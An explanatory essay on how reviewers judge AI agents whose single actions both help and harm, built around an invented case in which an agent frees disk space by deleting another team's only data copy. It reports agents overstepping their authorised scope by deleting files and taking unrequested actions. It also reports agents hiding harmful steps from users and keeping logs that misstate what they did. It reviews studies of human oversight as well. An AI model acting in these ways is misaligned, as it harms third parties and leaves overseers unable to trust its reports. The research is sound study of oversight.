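# How people judge AI agents whose actions do both good and harm

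## The questions a reviewer answers about one action with good and bad results

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages without waiting for a person to approve every step. An agent can take a *mixed-consequence action*, which is a single action with at least one beneficial and at least one harmful result. Suppose a release engineer asks an agent to free disk space on a shared server so that a software release can go out. The agent runs one command, which deletes a folder. The release succeeds, but another team loses its only copy of some survey data.

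The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a test of how far coding agents go beyond what the user authorized, includes a casual request to clean up a directory of five files. A cautious agent deletes the two trash files and asks about the rest. An overeager agent also deletes an old backup file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects reports of agents damaging files while they work, including some damage that users discovered late or never.

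A *reviewer* is anyone who evaluates what the agent did. Deciding whether the action was all right involves several judgements. The reviewer has to notice that the survey data are gone and judge whether the agent foresaw the loss, whether it caused the loss intentionally, and whether the loss was a means to the release or a side effect of it. The reviewer also has to judge how wrong the action was and who is responsible. An experiment that measures one of these judgements gives no direct evidence about the others.

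*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) puts most of these questions in order. In its account, a person first detects that an event has violated a norm, then establishes that an agent caused it, then judges whether the agent did so intentionally. If so, the person considers the agent's reasons. If not, the person considers whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. People follow this order by default, but less strictly when one fact answers several questions at once. Because detecting a violation comes first, a reviewer in the disk-space case who never learns of the missing data has no reason to ask the later questions.

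### Three versions of the deletion

The story so far leaves out what information the agent had. A reviewer would look for that in the *action trace*, the record of the agent's steps, which sometimes includes its stated reasoning. Here are three traces that would fit the story.

In the *informed* version, the agent opened the folder, read a note in which the survey team said it had no other copy, and deleted everything anyway. In the *unchecked* version, the agent picked the largest folder on the disk and deleted it unopened, though listing the contents would have taken one command. In the *instructed* version, the engineer believed the folder held leftover build files and told the agent to delete that folder, and the agent complied without looking inside.

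The command, the benefit and the harm are the same each time. The answers are not:

| | Informed | Unchecked | Instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent foresee the loss? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the release depend on the team losing its data? | No | No | No |
| Did the user ask for this deletion? | No | No | Yes |
| What remains to argue about | Whether the release could justify a known loss | Whether the agent should have looked | How much of the responsibility falls on the engineer |

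"Foresee" and "know" are imprecise words for software. In these versions, they mean only that the information was in the agent's trace before it acted. Whether people think a machine knows things in any fuller sense is a separate empirical question.

### Goal, means and side effect

The *goal* is the result the actor is trying to achieve, which here is enough free space for the release. A *means* is a result the actor brings about because it leads to the goal. A *side effect* is a result that is neither the goal nor a step needed to reach it.

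The emptied folder is plainly a means. The survey team's loss is harder to classify, because deleting the files and losing the data look like one event. A workable test is whether the plan would still succeed without the harm. If the team had kept a second copy on a laptop, the command would have freed just as many gigabytes, so the loss is a side effect. The loss would be a means if company policy reserved the disk space for the survey team for as long as any copy of its data existed, and the agent destroyed the last copy to end the reservation. In that case, a second copy on a laptop would have made the plan fail.

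Cushman and Young (2011) examine the distinction between means and side effect alongside the one between action and omission, as in killing someone and letting someone die. The disk-space case involves both an action and an omission, because the agent deleted the folder and the survey team failed to make a backup. Philosophers have given great importance to the distinction between means and side effect, most famously in the principle of double effect, according to which a harm that would be impermissible as a means may be permissible as a side effect.

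Other writers use "side effect" differently, which can cause confusion. Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) introduces the term for a result that the actor foresaw and did not care about. Read strictly, that excludes the loss in the unchecked version, since the agent never foresaw it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses the term much more broadly, to include deleting files, sending emails, spending money and using up the user's time. On that usage the deletion itself is a side effect, although here it is the means.

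### Foresight and intention

*Foresight* is the actor's expectation that a result will follow. *Intention* is harder to define, because the word covers both what an actor aims at and what she does intentionally, and these can differ. The criminal-law chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* defines intended effects as those an agent acts to bring about. She expects the foreseen side effects, and may even want them, but does not act to bring them about. By that standard, the agent in the informed version did not intend the loss.

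Even if the agent did not intend the data loss, it may have caused it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after realising that the water is poisoned. This person does not want to hurt anybody, but still poisons the inhabitants intentionally. So a reviewer can say, without contradiction, that the agent did not intend the loss and that it destroyed the data intentionally. An *intentionality judgement* is a person's answer to the question of whether an actor brought about a result intentionally. It records what the person thinks, which may not be the correct analysis of intentional action.

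Malle and colleagues describe the ordinary concept of intentional action as having five components: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. In the informed version, the trace shows something like belief and awareness, and the agent evidently had the skill to delete a folder. Nothing in the trace suggests that the agent wanted the loss or intended to cause it. A reviewer who checked for all five components would therefore hesitate to call the loss intentional. The *Knobe effect* is a reason to doubt that reviewers work this way. People call a foreseen side effect intentional far more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful.

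Professional evaluators also use "unintended" in a sense that concerns the user's intention. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that complete their tasks but cause harm, sets four conditions for an "unintended" outcome: it falls outside what the user asked for, a careful agent could have avoided it, it breaks a normal expectation of safety or context, and it arises from a plausible overreach or misreading. The informed deletion could meet all four conditions even if every lay reader called it intentional. The instructed deletion would fail the first, at least if the outcome under test is the folder's removal, because the user asked for that.

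### Wrongness, blame and responsibility

*Wrongness* is how morally bad a person judges an action to be, and *blame* is how much criticism they think the actor deserves for it. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, separates these from each other and from two simpler judgements, that an outcome is bad ("losing the survey data is terrible") and that a norm forbids or permits something ("agents may not delete other teams' folders"). A reviewer can make both of the simpler judgements without deciding whether the agent acted wrongly or how much blame it deserves.

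People judge mainly intentional actions as wrong, but they can blame an actor for an accident too. Kelly (2013), in *What Is an Excuse?*, considers what follows when someone acts wrongly but is not to blame. This might happen in the disk-space case if an administrator had mistakenly marked the survey folder as safe to delete. A reviewer could judge that destroying another team's data was wrong and still excuse whoever trusted the mark.

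*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) compares four things that such judgements might draw on: consequence, causation, belief and desire. The informed and unchecked versions have the same consequence and cause but differ in belief, so comparing them isolates the effect of belief. A reviewer who blames the agent in the unchecked version is probably blaming it for negligence. In Malle's terms, the agent *should have* prevented the loss because other people used the server, and *could have* because it was easy to look inside the folder. If the folder were encrypted, the agent would still have a duty to take care but could not discover the contents by looking, though it could still have asked someone.

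"Responsible" is the slipperiest word of the lot. Malle lists causality, obligation, the capacity to make moral decisions and deserving blame among its meanings, and notes that recent moral psychology has almost entirely abandoned it as a measure. The disk-space case shows why:

- "The agent is responsible for the loss" may mean only that its command erased the data.
- "The engineer is responsible for the server" states a duty.
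- "Software can't be responsible for anything" denies a capacity.
- "Who is responsible for this?", in the meeting afterwards, is usually a search for somebody to blame.

*Causal responsibility* means only how far an actor caused a result, not whether the actor deserves criticism. In the instructed version, the engineer's order and the agent's command both caused the result. A reviewer can accept that and still blame just the engineer, just the agent, or neither.

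A reviewer also has to account for the benefit. The *Model Spec* does this in two stages. First, an agent must stay within a scope of action that it and the user both understand, even if stepping outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. Second, within that scope, it should keep side effects small and favour reversible steps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this second stage as weighing concerns about irreversibility, proportion and bad surprises against quick, effective completion of the task. So even in the instructed version, where the engineer had authorised the deletion, there would be a reason to copy the folder elsewhere first. These are a developer's rules for its models, and a reviewer may weigh benefit and harm differently.

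### Who the reviewer is

The research includes three kinds of reviewer, who start with different knowledge of the case. *Lay participants* are members of the public who take part in a study, with no stake in the case and no special training. The researcher usually tells them what the agent knew and what harm followed.

*Users* have a stake in the result and often have much less information. The engineer in the example wanted the release to go out, and it did. According to the *Model Spec*, users typically see only the messages meant for them, and when a model reasons in a hidden chain of thought, users and developers get at most a summary of it. An engineer who wonders whether the agent foresaw the loss may have little more than its closing message as evidence.

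*Professional evaluators* work from the trace, using written criteria. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, includes instructions for people who check behaviour that an automatic evaluator has flagged. They first confirm that the behaviour occurred. They then look for violations that no task could excuse, such as crashing the system. For risky but common actions, such as deleting files, they consider whether the action was necessary or reasonable for the request and precise enough to avoid unintended side effects. The unchecked deletion might well count as reasonable, since freeing space means deleting something, but fail on precision. Evaluators can apply these criteria without judging intention or blame.

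An evaluator also depends on the quality of the record. *Overeager Coding Agents* requires logging every channel through which an agent could take an out-of-scope action, because the verdict can't account for actions that the observer misses.

A lay participant's answer is therefore evidence of how people judge a harm once they know about it, but it is little evidence of how often a busy user would find the harm.

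### How to read the experiments

Much of the evidence on moral judgement comes from *vignette studies*, in which participants judge a short written story. Researchers change details of the story to create different versions, called *conditions*, and give each group one version. They choose who reads which version at random (*random assignment*), so the groups should be alike on average apart from the version they read. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is the likely cause.

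*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) is a good example of the method. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether anyone fell seriously ill. Participants then answered separate questions on seven-point scales about how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally.

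This is a *between-subjects* design, because it compares judgments from different people. In a *within-subjects* design, the same person judges several versions. That cancels out the fact that some people are harsher raters than others, so it needs fewer participants. However, someone who reads the informed and unchecked deletions side by side can see that the study is about checking, which a person who reads only one may never think of. The between-subjects design is probably closer to ordinary review, where the reviewer judges one trace and has no other version to compare it with.

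All vignettes simplify real situations. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mental states* that real wrongdoing is often subtle and ambiguous, and that harmful outcomes are not always obvious. A smaller problem with rating scales is that an average can hide disagreement. An average blame rating of 4 out of 7 could mean that most people chose a score near 4, or that they were split between 1s and 7s.

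A *statistically significant* difference can be small. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p-value* is below .05, which means that a difference at least that big would turn up less than 5% of the time if the change to the story had no effect. The p-value depends heavily on the number of participants. *Effect size* measures how big the difference is. One common measure, *Cohen's d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the answers.

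A p-value and an effect size can diverge widely. Suppose blame ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 5,000 readers per version, averages of 4.0 and 4.1 give a p-value of about .001, even though the effect size (d) is only 0.07, too small to notice in practice. With 15 readers per version, averages of 4.0 and 5.0 give a sizable d of 0.67, but the p-value is about .08, which misses the usual .05 threshold.

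Studies with several factors often report *partial eta squared* instead. It is the share of the variation in the answers that one factor accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other factors. Stuart and Kneer report one effect with a p-value of .002 and a partial eta squared of .025, or 2.5%, and they advise giving it limited attention.

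## Whether reviewers notice the harm

The engineer in the disk-space case has to find out for herself that the survey data are gone, whereas a vignette would tell its reader. The agent's closing message may not mention the loss. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-operating agents on tasks where they can find evidence, before the final step, that the step will do harm. In three sets of runs, the agent carried out the harmful step without telling the user 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of the time. It carried out the step and told the user in at most 1.6% of runs.

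A fault that nobody notices can spread. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail their users, includes a case from Lovable, a service that builds web apps from a plain description. The agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault went unnoticed in more than 170 released apps.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

The *hit rate* is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer flags. A hit rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who flags every action has a hit rate of 100%.

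Users most want to know how many approved actions still hide a harm, which depends on how common harm is as well as how often reviewers catch it. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of which hide a harm, and reviewers never object to a harmless one. If they catch 39% of the harmful actions, a figure from an experiment with programmers described below, they stop 3.9 on average and approve the other 6.1, along with all 90 harmless ones. About 6% of the approved actions (6.1 of 96.1) then still hide a harm.

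False alarms would mainly waste effort. If the same reviewers also objected to 20% of the harmless actions, about 8% of the approved actions would contain a hidden harm, and more than four out of five objections would be mistaken.

Harm might also be much rarer than one action in ten. If it occurred in one action in a hundred, the share of approved actions that contain an unnoticed harm would fall to about 0.6%. This assumes that reviewers stay equally alert when they almost never find anything, and the experiment with programmers gives some reason to doubt that they do.

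### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, and the participant had to get it through automatic checks before submitting it. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

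The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce, and each participant met three conditions twice:

- **No defect:** the code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Blatant defect:** the code was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment exposed the problem.
- **Silent defect:** the code was wrong but passed the checks.

A *silent defect* is a fault in an agent's work that the available checks do not reveal. In one task, the agent had to subtract each member's refunds from their charges, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

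Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result, the 39% in the example above. Success varied widely by task. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund fault, but only one of 12 fixed a fault that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The 39% is an average over six faults, and a different six could have produced a very different figure.

It also counts repairs, and a few participants noticed a fault but failed to repair it. Including those faults, participants noticed about 32 of the 71, or 45%.

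### Where checking broke down

Few participants just accepted the passing checks. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something more, such as running the code again or asking the agent about it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each case got:

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks | 23 |
| Participant tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
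| Participant produced evidence of the fault and misread it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the fault | 28 |

A general check meant something like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Participants did only general checks in 23 of the 43 failures and stopped at the required checks in another six. So in 29 failures, about two thirds, they never tested any specific way the code might be wrong.

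The engineer in the disk-space case could easily do the same. If she asks the agent whether everything went well, it can truthfully answer that the disk has space and the release is out. To discover the loss, she would have to ask what was in the folder, which she would do only if she already suspected that it mattered to someone.

In five cases, the participant produced output that exposed the fault but didn't see what it meant. A reviewer may likewise miss the loss even when the trace contains the survey team's note.

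### Time, skill and recent failures

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the fault after finding it. But participants who caught the fault also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% against 43%, which would fit with stopping to read and think. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably indicate whether someone was about to catch a fault.

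More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the trend is more believable than the exact percentages. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing how to delegate to an agent is a different skill from knowing when its work is wrong.

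After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, their success rate on silent defects rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They did not check more often in the second half, but more of their checks exposed the fault, and they recognised it more often when they saw it. One participant suspected a "trap" after failing a task they had felt good about, and said this led them to check more thoroughly. Reviewers at work rarely get such feedback, so the first-half figure of 27.8% may be the better guide for those with no warning that the work contains hidden faults.

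Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This drop would be alarming if it held up, because it suggests that a single success is enough for people to relax again.

The samples are very small, though. The 50% comes from 12 participants and the 9.1% from six, and two more catches would have tripled the lower figure. The difference only just reaches significance (p = .046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. There was almost no difference between all the silent defects that came before a visible failure (38.9%) and all those that came after it (40%).

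Their preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users suggest the same. One interviewee described checking the system's work at first, then letting it work on its own once it had proved reliable. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. If people generally behave like this, a more reliable agent will make fewer harmful mistakes, but its reviewers will be less likely to catch each one.

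### Confidence as a guide to detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they answered 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed a defect than when they caught one (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first half of the session, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

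Across tasks, the share of faults that participants caught ranged from 8% to 75%, while their average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. Average confidence was 4.08 for the timetable fault that only one person fixed. Finding out about their earlier mistakes did not make participants noticeably less confident on the later silent defects.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Participants rated their checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. The researchers learned little from comparing different people's ratings, but comparing ratings from the same person was more useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

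So a manager would learn almost nothing from asking a reviewer "How sure are you?", and perhaps a little from asking "Did you check this one more carefully than usual?" But participants gave their ratings after the task, so those who found a bug may have felt more thorough because they had found it.

### What different trace displays change

If people miss faults because they don't know where to look, a better display of the agent's work might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser and the user sees its plan, every action, periodic summaries and screenshots.

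Participants in the first study found the existing display long and repetitive, and they missed consequential errors while using it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error was estimating the youth price after failing to find it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed this, and none of them reached the correct answer.

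A trace can be wrong as well as incomplete. One participant in the same study trusted a log that recorded three items added to a food order, but the basket contained two.

The second study compared three shorter displays. The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *Citation* display was a written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots as evidence. The *Specification* display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether each finished answer was correct.

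In the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this combined display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers misjudged | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
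| Flowchart (second study) | 39% | 8% | 391 s |
| Citation (second study) | 52% | 17% | 390 s |
| Specification (second study) | 65% | 0% | 525 s |
| Ordinary trace (third study) | 54% | 8% | 233 s |
| Combined display (third study) | 54% | 0% | 221 s |

The first two columns of figures are roughly hit rates and false-alarm rates. They are approximate for the second study because participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted that answer for some tasks. The times can't be compared between studies because participants in the second study thought aloud and those in the third had a soft limit of five minutes.

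In the second study, people did best with the Specification display and worst with the Flowchart. But each display had its own three tasks, so the Specification tasks may have been easier. People also took longer with the Specification display and returned to the full trace more often, because the list of requirements gave them little sense of what the agent had done.

The participants' explanations may be more useful than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. The unchecked deletion would also look reasonable as a flowchart: find the largest folder, delete it, confirm the free space, publish the release.

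The third study gives the fairest test, because it balanced the tasks across the two displays. Overall accuracy rose slightly with the combined display, from 72.9% to 77.1%. The effect size, measured by Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples), was 0.18. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the combined display does not appear to have helped them detect errors. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the combined display.

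The combined display did make people faster and more confident. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 seconds with the ordinary display (*g* = −0.65). When they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer was 4.82 out of 7 with the combined display and 3.64 with the ordinary one (*g* = 0.85). Both estimates are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% interval for the change in time includes zero, and the interval for the change in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

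Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks followed the agent's own account, so they also appeared beside requirements the agent wrongly believed it had met. In the disk-space case, a display like this would also fail to draw attention to the loss of the survey team's data, because keeping that data was never a requirement of the release. The list of assumptions looks more promising, if it included one such as "nobody else needs this folder".

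### Watching an agent while it works

Reviewers can also supervise an agent during the task, while they still have a chance to stop it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using mock websites with *dark patterns*, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. A typical example is a pre-ticked consent box for sharing the user's data.

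Each of the 22 participants completed tasks alone on eight of 16 websites and supervised Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording of Operator's run. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

Supervision helped on the whole. Participants who supervised avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the sites, equally often on four and less often on two. With the pre-ticked box, avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. On a site that made optional registration look compulsory, it fell from 40.0% to 25.0%. Each percentage is based on only about a dozen people.

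People avoided more manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, but they noticed less of it. They reported seeing no dark pattern 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. This happened because they often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, which protected them whether or not they had spotted the trick. A count of prevented harms can therefore exaggerate how much reviewers notice.

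Operator's own caution may also have contributed. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it stopped to ask for confirmation on five of the 16 sites. Even on those five, avoidance under supervision ranged from 25% to about 82%.

Participants tended to focus on what the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product it selected or the browser tab it opened, and missed manipulation elsewhere on the site. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Such narrow attention is a particular problem for side effects, which often affect people and files unrelated to the task. An engineer watching the agent clear the disk, for example, might focus on the increase in free space and miss damage to unrelated files.

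The study has limits. Participants watched recordings, so they could not redirect the agent as they could a live one, and real websites often combine several dark patterns. The harm in these tasks fell mainly on the user, who has a reason to look out for it.

### How developers review agents in practice

Few people seem to watch their agents this closely at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers mostly oversaw the agent before it started, by giving it instructions and planning with it, or after it finished. They rarely monitored it in real time, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

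For the review afterwards, the developers described four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the summary of changes or the agent's stated reasons for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it worked in an area they did not know.

Some of these habits failed in the experiments. Silent defects, by definition, get past the tests. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted wrong answers because the plan looked plausible. The programmers who knew the least Python, and who would most need to trust the agent, caught the fewest faults.

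Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since an agent can produce more than anyone has time to read. That seems fair, and not everyone used them all the time. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews show which shortcuts people take, but not how many faults they miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company, so the habits may partly reflect how people work there.

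*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. This approach is sensible when the risk is visible in advance, but it works badly when a routine task unexpectedly harms someone. Clearing disk space seems routine, so the engineer would probably focus on something else.

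### Unrequested harm beside a completed task

Most of these studies test errors in the task itself, such as a function that computes the wrong total or a wrong answer about aquarium passes. The disk-space case is different because the agent did what the user wanted but also harmed someone else. No published study appears to have measured how many reviewers find an unrequested harm to a third party hidden in the trace of a successfully completed task. Two experiments come fairly close.

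In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading private messages and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

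One group of participants approved or refused each action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions (the hit rate) and 5.9% of the necessary ones (the false-alarm rate). At those rates, if one action in ten were unrequested, just under 5% of approved actions would be unrequested. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, and they made up about 21% of the actions this group approved.

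In another group, an AI model approved routine actions and passed the rest to the reviewers, including all seven unrequested ones. These reviewers blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%, mostly because they had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when prompted. Yan added later recruits only to the group with standing rules, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

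The prompt in this experiment described each action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants did not have to search a trace for it. An approval therefore does not show that the participant missed anything. Thirty of the 34 people who ruled on every action approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, presumably because it seemed helpful. Twelve approved deleting the timesheet, and they may have read the prompt and decided that an old timesheet didn't matter. Yan's figures measure how often people refuse an unrequested action once somebody points it out. People would probably stop fewer such actions if they had to find them first.

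Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, came closer to testing whether people notice harm unprompted. Each of 300 people wrote a message for one of six situations, then chose between it and an agent's version, which did the job but included private information. The survey did not mention privacy until they had chosen. Some of the victims were third parties. In one situation, the agent's message helped a friend with a job opportunity but disclosed another candidate's traumatic experience. In another, a therapist's social media post revealed details of a patient's recovery.

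Of the participants, 48.0% preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. If participants had sent the agent's message only when they strictly preferred it, harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7% with their own messages to 38.4%. If they had also sent it when they thought both were good, harmful disclosure would have risen to 55.0%.

Zhang and colleagues afterwards listed the private details, asked each participant how harmful revealing them would be, and used that person's own ratings to decide what counted as harmful. Many people had therefore chosen a message containing something they later called harmful. The most likely explanation is that they had not noticed it or had not thought about its effect, rather than that they had seen it and not cared. But being asked about harm may also have made the details seem worse.

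Participants who kept their own, less revealing message had not necessarily noticed the privacy harm. Only 28.3% of participants both kept their own message and mentioned privacy as a reason. Others who kept theirs tended to give reasons such as its more personal tone.

The harm in this study was in a short message that participants had just read. In the disk-space case, it would be in one command among many, in a trace that the engineer might never open, which should make it harder to find. But for anyone who does read the trace, a command that deletes a folder is much easier to notice than a single wrong symbol in a function. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers find harm to third parties more or less often than the 39% for silent defects.

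Asking users about their experience will not establish whether reviewers notice the harm. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveys people on how easy it was to notice various kinds of agent failure, but they can only answer from experience about the failures they eventually discovered.

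## Why people call harmful side effects intentional

A reviewer finds that the survey data are gone and sees in the trace that the agent had read the team's note. The reviewer still has to decide whether the agent destroyed the data intentionally. The agent was only trying to free disk space, but if the Knobe effect carries over from human actors to AI agents, many people would still call the destruction intentional.

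### The chairman experiment

Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In the harm story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The help story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

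Most people who read the harm story (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the help story said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap when he gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill. The lieutenant knows that his order will move his soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or, in the help version, out of it, but he doesn't care either way. This time 77% of the harm group called the harm intentional, and 30% of the help group called the help intentional.

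People also blamed the harmful actors much more than they praised the helpful ones. Across the two experiments, blame averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, while praise averaged 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional (a correlation of .53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise might be why people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones, but a correlation cannot show which judgement comes first.

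### Intentional without being intended

According to what philosophers call the *simple view*, a person does something intentionally only if she intends to do it. The chairman intended to make money, not to cause the side effect, so on this view the side effect was not intentional in either story. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but withdrew the claim after reading a draft of Knobe's paper.

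McCann (2005) asked three differently worded questions about the harm story, as Pettit and Knobe report in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*. 64% of people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 42% that he intended to harm it, and 27% that harming it was his intention. These results make it difficult for a defender of the simple view to maintain that people used "intentionally" loosely and really thought the chairman intended the harm.

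The simple view could still be the correct theory of intentional action, because ordinary speakers can be wrong. Knobe himself says this, and *Chairmen, Cocaine, and Car Crashes* (2013) argues that the effect is an error of judgement. The dispute matters more for training professional evaluators than for predicting what an untrained reviewer will say.

### How general the effect is

In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave a slightly shortened chairman story to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. This gap is wider than in nearly all earlier studies of the story, though many of those were small and had wide margins of error.

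The Germans gave the chairman 5.18 for blame and 2.44 for praise, on a scale from 1 to 6. Their answers about intentionality account for only about half of that 2.74-point gap. Among people who said he acted intentionally, blame averaged 5.34 and praise 3.90. Among people who said he didn't, blame averaged 3.70 and praise 2.32. The 110 people who thought he harmed the environment unintentionally therefore still blamed him a good deal.

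Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers (2023) propose that people blame the chairman for both the harm and his indifference to it, and that the total blame is the sum of the two. By the same reasoning, his indifference in the help story should reduce any credit he gets for the result.

Some groups in the German sample showed a stronger effect than others. The figures below are differences in percentage points, after adjusting for other characteristics such as age and income:

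| Comparison | Calling the harm intentional | Calling the help intentional | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +2.5 | −2.2 | +4.7 |
| First-generation immigrants, compared with natives | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
| Managers, compared with non-managers | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |

The gender difference is significant only at the 10% level, while the other two are significant at the 1% level. But Schmidt-Petri and colleagues stress that these analyses are exploratory. They had no strong hypotheses beforehand and examined many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They speculate that language skills or different moral norms explain the result for immigrants, and that managers find it easier to see the story from the chairman's point of view. The effect across the whole sample was still large. Which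 story people read explained almost all of the variation the researchers could explain, and personality traits explained practically none.

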